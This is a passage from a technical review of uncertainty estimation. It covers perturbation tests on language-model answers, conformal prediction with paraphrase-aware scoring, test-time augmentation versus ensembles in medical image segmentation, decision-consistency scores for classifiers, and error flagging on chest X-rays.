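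Their experiments give mixed evidence that the test finds the right changes. They added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a medical question. None of the four medical roles significantly changed the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while the four unrelated roles did in five of eight cases. In another experiment, they edited patient descriptions. Some edits, such as a new name, shouldn't affect the recommended treatment, while others, such as a new cholesterol level, should. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected 23% of the important edits for Mistral 7B, the best result, and 4% for GPT-3.5, according to Rauba and colleagues' conference poster. Either the test missed real changes in the answers or the models ignored the edits.

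*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), an earlier version of the work, applied the test to paraphrases. The p-value was below 0.05 for 5% of paraphrases with GPT-3.5, 15% with GPT-4 and 33% with Gemma 2 9B. Chance should produce about 5%, so GPT-3.5 showed no sign of sensitivity. That version shuffled the similarity scores instead of the answers. The 2025 paper abandoned this method because scores that share an answer are not independent, so the older percentages are only a rough guide.

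A small p-value shows that the wording affects the answer, but not that the original answer is wrong. To use any of these scores as an alarm, the operator has to learn which values tend to accompany errors, using examples with known answers.

### Setting a threshold on held-out data

A simple way to set a threshold is to fix the false alarm rate. The operator collects, say, 1,000 examples that the model answered correctly and sorts them by disagreement. A threshold just above the 950th score would flag about 5% of them. If the score is coarse, there may be no threshold that gives a rate close to 5%. With six views, for example, label stability has only seven possible values.

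These examples must be held out, meaning that they played no part in designing the detector. Otherwise the threshold will suit them better than it suits new inputs. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) therefore uses one part of its labelled images to learn the weights of the views and the rest to set the threshold.

Conformal prediction uses a threshold from held-out data to produce a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Each possible answer gets a nonconformity score, which is high if the answer seems unlikely. For a 90% rate with 99 held-out questions, the operator scores the correct answer to each question and uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new question, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

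The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the held-out questions and the new one must be equally likely to have come in any order. The new question's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it falls within the threshold 90% of the time. The chance that the set contains the right answer is called its coverage. With n held-out questions and a permitted error rate of α, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no scores are tied. This is an average over questions, so coverage can be lower on a difficult topic.

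A detector can use the number of answers in the set as a warning signal. If the set contains one answer, the model is probably fairly sure. If it contains four, the detector could refer the question to a person.

### Thresholds when the wording changes

Exchangeability fails if the held-out questions keep their original wording but users rephrase the new ones. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a score meant to withstand this. A language model writes six paraphrases of each multiple-choice question. A small added network reads the main model's internal signals for each paraphrase and gives every answer option a probability. An option's nonconformity score is 1 minus its probability, averaged over the paraphrases.

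This average would be 0.5 for every option of both inputs A and B in the entropy table, so it cannot distinguish them. Xin and colleagues also tried taking the worst score across the paraphrases, which would be 0.5 for each option of A and 1 for each option of B. In their tests, the worst-case score produced sets about 5% to 15% larger than the average.

The usual guarantee holds if nobody rewords the questions, or if the same process rewords both the held-out and the new ones. If only the new questions are reworded, the guarantee requires a further assumption, which Xin and colleagues call distributional closedness. It says that paraphrasing a reworded question produces the same paraphrases, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original. The six paraphrases then have the same distribution whichever version the user typed, so the scores are exchangeable again.

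Real paraphrasers are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, and Xin and colleagues do not show that theirs does. They also prove the weaker result that if the two ranges of paraphrases differ by ε on average, coverage changes by at most ε times the number of paraphrases. With six paraphrases and a difference of 0.05, coverage could drop by up to 30 percentage points, so the bound is of little use unless the match is very close.

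Measured coverage was usually much closer to the target. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with a 90% target. For the last column, Xin and colleagues trained the added network only on original wordings and averaged three runs.

| Test | No rewording | All questions reworded | Only new questions reworded | Only new questions reworded, three-run check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.9% | 89.9% | 92.1% | 85.5% |
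| CosmosQA (reading) | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 90.5% | 90.2% | 93.2% | 89.5% |
| HaluDial (dialogue) | 92.7% | 90.4% | 95.9% | 87.6% |
| HaluSum (summaries) | 95.1% | 90.5% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

When only the new questions changed, the sets contained the right answer more than 92% of the time in all the main results, but less than 90% of the time on four of the five tests in the three-run check. On MMLU, they missed the right answer 14.5% of the time instead of 10%. The main figures may be somewhat high by chance, since the full method averaged 89.8% across the five tests in another three-run comparison.

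That comparison also shows that the paraphrases contributed less than the added network. With the main model's own probabilities and one wording, the sets contained 2.89 options on average. Adding the network without paraphrases reduced this to 1.37, and the full method reduced it to 1.33. Averaging over paraphrases mainly made the sets more stable. The number of options that differed between the sets for an original question and its rewording fell from 0.20 to 0.17. Without the network, averaging the model's own probabilities over six paraphrases lowered coverage from 91.4% to 86.1%.

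The full method was 23 to 83 times slower than a single run, mostly because writing the paraphrases took so long. Its guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrary rewriting of new questions. An attacker who chooses the wording to defeat the detector breaks the exchangeability that the threshold depends on.

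## What disagreement measures in image models

The right response to an alarm depends on the kind of uncertainty that caused it. A sharper scan may reduce data uncertainty, while more training images reduce model uncertainty. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which kind test-time augmentation measures.

### The case for data uncertainty

Murat Ayhan and Philipp Berens proposed in 2018 that the spread of predictions across altered views of an image measures data uncertainty. They used a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. According to *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, a systematic review, they made 128 views of each photograph by cropping, resizing and changing the colours. Their score was the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the predictions. If the middle half ran from 0.35 to 0.75, the score would be 0.40.

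When Ayhan and Berens referred the most uncertain photographs to a medical expert, the network's AUROC on the rest improved. High uncertainty therefore marks photographs that are difficult for the network. But a photograph can be difficult because it is blurred or because the training data contained too few like it, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Wang and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for the same classification. They describe a scan with the formula

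X = T_β(X₀) + e

Here X₀ is an underlying image of the anatomy, T_β flips, rotates or rescales it by amounts β, e is noise, and X is the scan that the network receives. β and e are unknown for a given scan, so the method draws them at random many times. The spread of the network's outlines then shows how much they depend on how the scan happened to be recorded. Wang and colleagues call this spread data uncertainty because β and e are properties of the scan rather than the network.

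They tested the method on MRI scans of fetal brains and brain tumours and compared it with test-time dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units on each run to approximate an ensemble of trained networks with less computation. Dropout placed most of its uncertainty along the edge of the predicted brain or tumour. It often assigned low uncertainty to larger areas that the network had wrongly included or missed, many of which augmentation marked as uncertain.

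Augmentation also improved accuracy more than dropout did. The Dice score measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the correct one, and 100% is a perfect match. For a U-Net, a common segmentation network, the average score on fetal brains was 91.9% with one run, 92.0% with dropout and 92.9% with augmentation. On brain tumours, the corresponding scores for a three-dimensional U-Net were 88.4%, 88.5% and 89.4%.

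These results show that augmentation can reveal errors that dropout misses, but they do not show which kind of uncertainty augmentation measures. A test for data uncertainty would compare the spread with disagreement among experts, but each fetal scan had only one agreed outline because a senior radiologist had corrected the first radiologist's work. A test for model uncertainty would need scans that differ from the training data in a known way, which the experiments did not include.

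### The invariance argument

*ValUES* argues for the opposite classification from the way networks learn. The argument has four steps:

1. **Training.** Training on flipped and noisy copies of images rewards a network for giving every copy the correct label.
2. **Invariance.** A perfectly trained network gives the correct label a probability of 1 for every copy. Its prediction for a training image then doesn't depend on the view, so the mutual information between view and label is 0.
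3. **New images.** If the mutual information for a new image is above 0, the image can't be one of the training images. It must differ from them in some way.
4. **Reducibility.** If engineers added the new image to the training set and retrained the network, the disagreement on it would disappear. Uncertainty that more data can remove is model uncertainty.

Perfect training is impossible when labels conflict. If three of four radiologists include a pixel in a nodule, no prediction can match all four. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because the best prediction is a 75% probability in every view. The disagreement between views is therefore 0 bits, while the average entropy within views is 0.81 bits, so an ideal network would separate the two kinds of uncertainty even with conflicting labels.

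Real networks may not reach that ideal. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to 20% of the images in two sets of small photographs. A network trained with flips and crops learned the rare but correctly labelled images. The probability it gave to the random labels stayed low for most of training and rose only towards the end. D'souza and colleagues attribute this rise to memorisation. If training stops earlier, the network may not answer consistently across views of a mislabelled image. Some disagreement could then come from faulty labels, a source of data uncertainty.

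The inference about new images is also weaker than it seems, because almost every image a working system receives, including ordinary ones, is absent from its training set. Disagreement shows that the network's learned invariance to flips and noise did not carry over to a particular image, but not that the image is unusual. Agreement doesn't show that an image is familiar either, since a network can give a strange image the same label under every perturbation.

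A better test of whether disagreement is reducible is whether training on more images of the same kind would lower it on other new images. Retraining on the image itself is too easy a test, because a network can memorise the result of one coin toss without being able to predict the next. More training images would probably reduce disagreement under flips, since a mirrored image contains exactly the same information as the original and an ideal network would treat the two alike.

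Added noise is different because it destroys information. If noise hides a faint blood vessel in half of the views, even an ideal network should give the vessel a lower probability in those views, so training could not remove the disagreement. The invariance argument is therefore convincing for flips and right-angle rotations, but Wang and colleagues' classification fits added noise better.

Wang and colleagues also calculate disagreement differently from *ValUES*. They take only the winning label from each view and compute the entropy of these labels, while *ValUES* computes mutual information from the probabilities. Suppose half the views give a pixel a 45% chance of being tumour and the other half 55%. The winning labels split evenly, so their entropy is 1 bit, but the mutual information is only 0.007 bits because the probabilities barely differ. Small changes can therefore produce a high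 label entropy on a blurred edge, where the probability is close to 50%. Some data uncertainty does enter the label entropy, and a test of mutual information can't rule this out.

### How *ValUES* tested the two claims

*ValUES* used images with known sources of both kinds of uncertainty.

| Images | Source of data uncertainty | Source of model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated 3D shapes | Spheres with blurred edges, which three simulated raters outline differently | Cubes, and spheres with a new brightness or position |
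| 901 lung nodules in CT scans | Differences between the outlines of four raters | Non-solid nodules, after training on solid and partly solid ones; in a separate test, malignant nodules after training on benign ones |
| Street scenes | Five labels, such as "road", that change at random to a second version ("road 2") one time in three | Photographs of real cities, after training on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* |

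The changes in the last column, called distribution shifts, made the task harder, as intended. A single network's Dice score fell from 81% on solid and partly solid nodules to 61% on non-solid ones.

The study compared a single network run once, dropout with ten runs, an ensemble of five separately trained networks, test-time augmentation, and a stochastic segmentation network, which learns to produce several plausible outlines of the same object. The test-time augmentations were flips and added noise, which the networks had also seen in training.

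For the three approaches that vary the network or the view, *ValUES* calculated the disagreement between predictions and the average entropy within single predictions. It correlated each uncertainty map with a map of where the raters disagreed, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relation. It also used AUROC to measure how well each score separated shifted images from ordinary ones. If disagreement measures only model uncertainty, it should detect the shifts but not match the map of rater disagreement. The average entropy should do the reverse.

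### Clean on artificial shapes, mixed on lung nodules

The first table gives the correlations with rater disagreement, measured on ordinary images.

| Images | Augmentation: average entropy | Augmentation: disagreement | Ensemble: average entropy | Ensemble: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Lung nodules, texture test | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Lung nodules, malignancy test | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
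| Street scenes | 0.26 | −0.16 | 0.27 | −0.23 |

The second table gives the AUROC for detecting shifted images. Each image's score comes from its most uncertain patch. For the 3D shapes, the table shows the test in which ordinary images had blurred edges and shifted ones had sharp edges.

| Shift | Single network: confidence | Dropout: disagreement | Augmentation: average entropy | Augmentation: disagreement | Ensemble: disagreement |
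|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 3D shapes | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Non-solid nodules | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Malignant nodules | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Real cities | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

On the artificial shapes, the two measures behaved much as the invariance argument predicts. Blur raised the average entropy of the ordinary images, so average entropy tended to rank them as more suspicious than the new shapes. Disagreement was much less affected by blur and detected the shift well. Results on the street scenes were similar.

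In the lung nodule images, disagreement between views followed the raters' disagreement almost as closely as average entropy did. Raters mostly differed about where a nodule ends, and the network's outlines also tended to vary there. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty did not help detect the shift to malignant nodules, since even a single network's confidence detected it about equally well. That result depends on how the pixel scores are combined. When *ValUES* averaged only the scores above a cutoff, augmentation's AUROC for malignant nodules was 0.70 with disagreement and 0.53 with average entropy.

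*ValUES* concludes that augmentation is best suited to measuring model uncertainty and that this disproves the earlier classification. Its figures support a narrower conclusion, that disagreement between views behaves much like disagreement between separately trained networks. On real scans, neither measures only model uncertainty. The stochastic segmentation network is a better option for an operator who wants to know where experts would disagree. The variation among its outlines correlated with the raters' disagreement at 0.59 and 0.55 in the two nodule tests and 0.70 on street scenes.

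### Finding bad segmentations

An operator who only wants to catch bad outputs has less need to know the type of uncertainty. To test how well uncertainty scores identify bad outputs, *ValUES* accepted images in order from most to least certain and averaged the error of the accepted images (1 minus the Dice score) over all possible cutoffs. Lower results are better.

On ordinary nodules, augmentation and the ensemble performed almost equally when disagreement was taken from the most uncertain patch. Augmentation scored 0.175 in the texture test and the ensemble 0.176 (lower is better), and both scored 0.188 in the malignancy test. Dropout scored 0.195 and 0.206. Augmentation did better than the ensemble on non-solid nodules (0.335 vs. 0.382) but worse on malignant nodules (0.281 vs. 0.244). These shifted results varied widely between training runs, so they don't show which method is better.

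Disagreement was less useful for finding bad segmentations of street scenes, even though it detected the move to real cities very well. On ordinary game images, with scores summed over the whole image, disagreement under augmentation scored 0.261, worse than the 0.242 from the single network's confidence, which needed no extra runs. *ValUES* suggests that the large areas with randomly changed labels were an important cause of failure here. Disagreement largely leaves out the uncertainty that comes from such labels. The entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes both that uncertainty and disagreement, scored 0.243.

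Across all its tests, *ValUES* found that the ensemble was the most reliable method and that augmentation was often an adequate, lighter alternative. But augmentation doesn't always save computation after training. For the 3D images, augmentation took 16 runs per image, while the ensemble took five. For street scenes, augmentation took four.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not settled the classification. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls *ValUES* the most comprehensive experiment of its kind on segmentation, but criticises the labels in its street scenes. They change at random one time in three, which the paper considers a poor imitation of real ambiguity because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce them perfectly. This weakens the evidence for a clean separation, which clearly appeared only in the street scenes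 and the artificial shapes. The paper also objects that *ValUES* tested methods for data uncertainty and model uncertainty separately instead of combining them. The 2026 paper still lists augmentation among the methods for data uncertainty.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes augmentation as a way to estimate data uncertainty, citing Wang and colleagues. *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling* (2025) instead groups augmentation with dropout and ensembles as an approximation to Bayesian inference. Readers therefore can't tell what a score measures from the name a paper gives it.

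The evidence that augmentation finds errors is more consistent. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* used six views, made with flips and right-angle rotations, to find wrongly labelled pixels in photographs of retinal blood vessels. The AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.722 for dropout with 30 runs. On photographs from two other collections, the AUROC for augmentation stayed above 0.83 even though the Dice score fell by 6.5 points. The comparison probably understates what dropout can do, because the experiment applied dropout immediately before the network's final step and nearly all of the network was therefore the same on every run.

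Augmentation did less well against a stronger method. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) compared the two using models built on SAM2, a large pretrained image model. The stronger method added ten separately initialised decoders, the parts that turn the image model's signals into labels. This partial ensemble gave the most useful uncertainty scores on photographs of city streets, and augmentation fell between it and a single network. The augmented views included upside-down streets, which Landgraf and colleagues say may exaggerate uncertainty, although augmentation worked best with them included.

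*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) reports that researchers widely rank full ensembles among the best methods in brain tumour segmentation. It also cites an earlier comparison, QU-BraTS, in which no single method dominated.

### What separately trained networks add

All the views in an augmentation ensemble pass through the same network, so anything the network has learned wrongly can affect all their predictions. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) explains that separately trained networks can reach different solutions. They therefore need not make the same mistakes.

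With the artificial shapes in *ValUES*, a network trained only on spheres of one brightness could learn to recognise either the shape or the brightness. If one network learned shape and another learned brightness, they would disagree about a cube of the familiar brightness. Flipping the cube changes neither property, so each network would probably give the same answer in every view. An augmentation ensemble built on either network would then fail to flag the cube.

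It is unclear how often this happens in practice. When none of the artificial images had blurred edges, augmentation and the ensemble both detected the new shapes with an AUROC of 0.95. The networks may all have learned similar rules, or the added noise may have exposed the weakness that flips could not expose.

Every network in a trained ensemble receives the same image, so the ensemble can't show directly whether a small rotation or a little more noise would have changed the answer. Varying both the network and the image would measure sensitivity to both, but the gain may be small. When Wang and colleagues added dropout to augmentation, the U-Net's Dice score on fetal brains rose only from 92.88% to 92.90%. Separately trained networks might add more than dropout did.

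Neither method is likely to capture differences in how experts label images. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) makes this point about augmentation. If all the training outlines come from a hospital that includes a margin of healthy tissue around each tumour, every network trained on them will tend to include the margin, however the scan is rotated. Their outlines will agree closely, even if radiologists at another hospital would draw the edge differently.

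## When disagreement adds to the model's own confidence

Measuring disagreement takes extra runs, and a classifier's confidence score from a single run is already hard to beat at detecting errors. *Failure detection in medical image classification* (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images and found that none consistently beat plain softmax confidence. A larger comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2023), also ranked a simple softmax score best overall. The October 2026 study by Kalita and Singh tests whether disagreement can improve on this kind of score.

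### The decision consistency study

Kalita and Singh kept their six perturbations mild. They rotated each image by 2 degrees, raised its brightness by 10%, raised its contrast by 10%, added faint noise, blurred it slightly and compressed it as a JPEG. For each image they recorded label stability and confidence deviation, the average change in the highest probability. The consistency score gives the two equal weight:

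consistency = (label stability + 1 − confidence deviation) / 2

If five of the six views keep the label and confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90) / 2, or about 0.87.

The images came from CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), a collection of landscape and street scenes, and OCTMNIST (retinal scans). The size of a change in pixels was a poor predictor of its effect. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression altered the pixels about half as much as the brightness change did, but it flipped 21.7% of the labels given by one group of networks, compared with 2.8% for brightness. As a check that the original labels still applied, a vision-language model classified 360 altered photographs, and it gave every one its original class. The altered retinal scans were not checked this way.

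The 201 evaluations cover five groups of models, each run with three random seeds:

- Frozen convolutional networks keep what they learned from ImageNet, and only a new final layer learns the task.
- Frozen transformers use the same recipe with a newer type of network, which processes an image as a grid of patches.
- Natively trained networks learned CIFAR-10 from start to finish.
- A mixed collection of 13 frozen networks covers a wider range of designs.
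- Last-layer ensembles attach five separately trained final layers to one frozen network.

### Why a flip requires a small margin

The study's central result links a changed label to the margin, the gap between the two highest raw scores on the unaltered image. A perturbation shifts the raw score of every class. Call the margin γ, the shift in the winning class's score Δ₁, and the shift in a rival's score Δ₂. The proof has four steps:

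1. The winning class leads every rival by at least γ, so a rival must close a gap of at least γ to take over.
2. The perturbation closes that gap by Δ₂ − Δ₁. A flip therefore requires γ ≤ Δ₂ − Δ₁.
3. This difference can't exceed |Δ₁| + |Δ₂|.
4. For any two numbers, |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| ≤ √2 × √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²). The second square root is at most ‖Δ‖, the size of the whole shift, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts over all classes.

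If the label flips, then γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖. This holds for any classifier and any perturbation.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives a photograph raw scores of 4 for cat and 1 for fox, a margin of 3. The table shows three possible shifts.

| Shift in cat and fox scores | Size of shift | √2 × size | New scores | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 1.41 | 2 | 3 and 2 | Cat |
| −2 and +2 | 2.83 | 4 | 2 and 3 | Fox |
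| +2 and +2 | 2.83 | 4 | 6 and 3 | Cat |

The first shift has size 2, which is less than the margin of 3, so it cannot flip the label whatever its direction. The other two are large enough, but only one of them moves the scores towards each other, so only that one can flip the label.

### When the extra runs are redundant

Whether a perturbation flips the label depends on the raw scores of the unaltered image and on how the perturbation shifts them. A single run already provides the raw scores, so the extra runs can add information only about the shifts.

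A classifier that gives two photographs the same scores, 4 for cat and 1 for fox, is 95% confident that each shows a cat, even if one shows a fox. Disagreement between predictions on perturbed copies can help separate the two only if wrong predictions tend to shift differently from right ones with the same scores. If both kinds shift alike, some labels will flip and others won't, but the flips won't help identify which labels are wrong.

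Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. If the shifts are independent of correctness once the raw scores are known, then

P(correct | raw scores, label stability, confidence deviation) = P(correct | raw scores)

In that case, no detector that uses disagreement can have a higher AUROC than the best possible detector based on the raw scores alone. The proof doesn't show that real images meet the condition, so the researchers tested whether they do.

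They sorted the images in each of 84 evaluations into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they measured how well the size of the shift separated right predictions from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and only 37 of the 84 evaluations scored above 0.5. Label stability reached 0.535 within the groups, but part of its advantage over guessing may come from the small remaining differences in margin. So on ordinary images, the perturbations shifted right and wrong predictions by similar amounts. The labels that flipped were mostly those with small margins, which could already be identified as doubtful from the margin alone.

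### Results on clean images

The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong labels on unaltered test images.

| Models | Evaluations | Plain confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Natively trained networks | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed collection | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
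| Last-layer ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score did worse than plain confidence in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks the gap was 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073, and the score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Label stability did worst, partly because it is so coarse that most images share the top value.

Disagreement added almost nothing to confidence here, although a detector that does worse than confidence alone can still help when combined with it. Adding label stability to a statistical model that already used confidence and margin raised the AUROC by 0.001, and adding both disagreement measures lowered it by 0.001.

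Operators most need help catching confident mistakes. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, the results were 0.508 for label stability, 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.773 for the margin. These figures rest on only about 15 errors per evaluation, but they provide no evidence that mild perturbations reveal mistakes that confidence misses.

Kalita and Singh also tried to improve the score. Confidence deviation ignores changes of label, so a switch from "cat" at 90% to "fox" at 90% counts as no change. They tested two definitions that register the switch and a third that rescales the original. The best of the three raised the frozen convolutional networks' AUROC from 0.819 to 0.833. Changing the weights of the score's two parts made no difference. Stronger perturbations lowered AUROC, which fell on the natively trained networks from 0.903 at the mildest of five strengths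 to 0.755 at the strongest.

### Averaging worked better than disagreement

For the natively trained networks, Kalita and Singh improved on plain confidence by averaging the confidence over mirrored copies and copies shifted by two pixels. This raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. On the mixed collection, averaged and plain confidence both scored 0.865, while agreement between labels scored 0.742.

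Kalita and Singh explain that averaging the confidence across views can improve the estimate of how likely the label is to be right, whereas agreement is a second, noisier measure of the same thing. Their own redundancy condition makes the result harder to explain. If the shifts under these views contained no information about correctness beyond the raw scores, no use of the views could beat the best possible single-run score. So either a better single-run score exists than any they tested, or the mirrored and shifted views contain useful information that measures of disagreement fail to extract. These views also differ from the six mild changes, so the test of shift size at a fixed margin does not cover them. An operator who can run the model a few extra times should at least try averaging the confidence before measuring the spread.

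### Noisy images are an exception

The redundancy condition can fail if something has distorted the raw scores. Kalita and Singh tested the natively trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of photographs damaged by 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Over the whole set, the consistency score was slightly worse than plain confidence, at 0.828 against 0.835. Compared with the margin, it was 0.05 to 0.11 better on the four kinds of noise and about 0.04 worse on blurred photographs.

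Noise made the networks badly overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points higher than accuracy. Blur was the most useful perturbation on these images, with an AUROC of 0.878 by itself, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label produced by the noise is likely to change, while one based on the animal's shape will more often survive. Two noisy images with the same raw scores can therefore respond differently to blurring depending on whether the label is right. Kalita and Singh found a similar benefit on adversarial images, where an attacker has raised the confidence in a wrong label.

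Across the 19 corruptions, adding disagreement to confidence helped more where the model was more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88). But these gains came from a combining model trained on labelled examples of the same corruption. The table shows how much of the gain on noisy images remained when the combining model was trained on other data.

| Labelled images used to fit the combining model | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
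|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| All corruptions except noise | +0.002 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |

On blurred images, a model combining disagreement with confidence lowered the AUROC by 0.046 when it was fitted on the other families of corruption. The two signals need different weights on noisy and clean images, and the model can't learn the right weights for a type of corruption that is missing from its training data.

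Kalita and Singh conclude that disagreement helps only under a shift that the operator has already observed and labelled. This is slightly too strict, because the blur score needs no combining model. The operator would have to know that a camera produces noisy pictures, but could then use the score without labelling any of them. However, blur was chosen by comparing the six perturbations on images with known answers.

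### A guarantee against flips

With the inequality, Kalita and Singh can also predict from a single run that an image won't flip. They run all six perturbations on each of 1,000 calibration images, which need no labels, and record √2 times the largest shift for each image. To limit failures to 5%, they use the 951st smallest of these values as a threshold. A new image gets a no-flip certificate if its margin is above the threshold.

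A certified image can flip only if √2 times its own largest shift is also above the threshold. If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, this happens at most 5% of the time. Certifying a new image takes only one run, because the decision depends only on its margin.

At the 5% level, the method certified 23.2% of images across 84 evaluations. Only 0.02% of all images were certified and then flipped, with 0.3% in the worst evaluation. The method certified 63.5% of STL-10 images for the transformers but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks. The 5% limit applies to the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, so the guarantee adds nothing in the CIFAR-10 case, where that share can't exceed 1.2%.

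Six mild changes to a certified image are unlikely to alter its label, but the label may still be wrong. Certified images were labelled correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. But certification selects images with large margins, so a margin threshold that accepts the same number of images would work as well.

### Stable and wrong on retinal scans

The retinal scans show that a model's labels can be stable even when many of them are wrong. Each scan belongs to one of four classes: abnormal blood vessel growth, diabetic swelling, drusen (small deposits under the retina) or normal. A frozen ResNet-18 classified 62.9% of the test scans correctly, yet on average 91.3% of the views kept the original label. One of the six changes, a rotation of 2 degrees, moved no pixels because the scans were only 28 pixels wide. Without that view, average label stability would be about 90%,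 still far above the accuracy.

Kalita and Singh track the problem using the consistency-accuracy gap, which is accuracy minus the average consistency score. For this network, the gap was 0.629 − 0.930 = −0.301. A large negative gap means that many predictions are stable but wrong.

Training experiments give only limited support to the idea that a network trained on everyday photographs has learned stable features that don't distinguish retinal diseases. Training the final layer for longer left the gap at −0.310. Retraining the whole network on the scans raised accuracy to 74.2% and shrank the gap to −0.156. But a ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of −0.206. Partway through its training, when it was about as accurate as the frozen network, its gap was −0.331.

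In the training data, 47.2% of scans were normal and only 8.0% showed drusen, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable under perturbation as its other labels. Training on these proportions had biased the model towards common classes, and a little blur or noise doesn't remove that bias.

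The standard correction adds the following amount to the raw score of each class:

ln(share of the class in the test data / share of the class in the training data)

For drusen, this is ln(0.25 / 0.080), or +1.14. For normal scans it is ln(0.25 / 0.472), or −0.64. Suppose a scan has raw scores of 2.0 for normal and 0.5 for drusen, both higher than the corrected scores of the other two classes. The correction changes the normal score to 1.36 and the drusen score to 1.64, so the label becomes drusen.

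Across 33 evaluations on the retinal scans, the correction shrank the average gap from −0.264 to −0.162, a recovery of about 40%. The share of drusen scans that the networks recognised rose from 14% to 53%. These results relied on the true proportions in the test set, which an operator may not know. When an algorithm estimated the proportions from unlabelled scans, the gap shrank only to −0.224, a recovery of about 15%.

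In a second experiment, Kalita and Singh deliberately produced the same fault by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the CIFAR-10 training data. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but it gave 82% of the altered views the same label as the original images. The gap grew from −0.060 to −0.175, and the correction reduced it to −0.083. Unequal class proportions can therefore cause stable errors, though more than half of the gap on the retinal scans remains unexplained.

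Confidence also performed poorly on the retinal scans, where its AUROC for frozen convolutional networks was 0.778, the lowest of the four collections. The consistency score did even worse, at 0.693, so disagreement isn't necessarily useful where confidence performs poorly.

### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

Medical studies from other groups test whether these results hold beyond small photographs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. They wanted to know which of the findings a network flagged, such as fluid around the lungs, were false. Between 47% and 66% of the flagged findings were false.

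One study compared the margin, measured as the distance between a network's raw score and its decision threshold, with the change in probability when the X-ray was mirrored. A model fitted on NIH patients combined the two. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct flags from incorrect ones.

| Network and hospital | Margin | Mirror disagreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.646 |
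| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.625 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| Vision transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.661 |
| Vision transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.664 |
| Vision transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.676 |

Adding disagreement to the margin changed the AUROC by between −0.016 and +0.018. The AUROC rose slightly at Stanford and fell slightly in Hanoi, which agrees with the finding that a combination fitted in one setting may not suit another. However, the test was unfavourable to disagreement because it used a single altered view, and the networks had seen mirrored X-rays in training, which teaches them to ignore the change. The margin also included an average over the original and mirrored images, so the baseline already contained part of any benefit from the second view.

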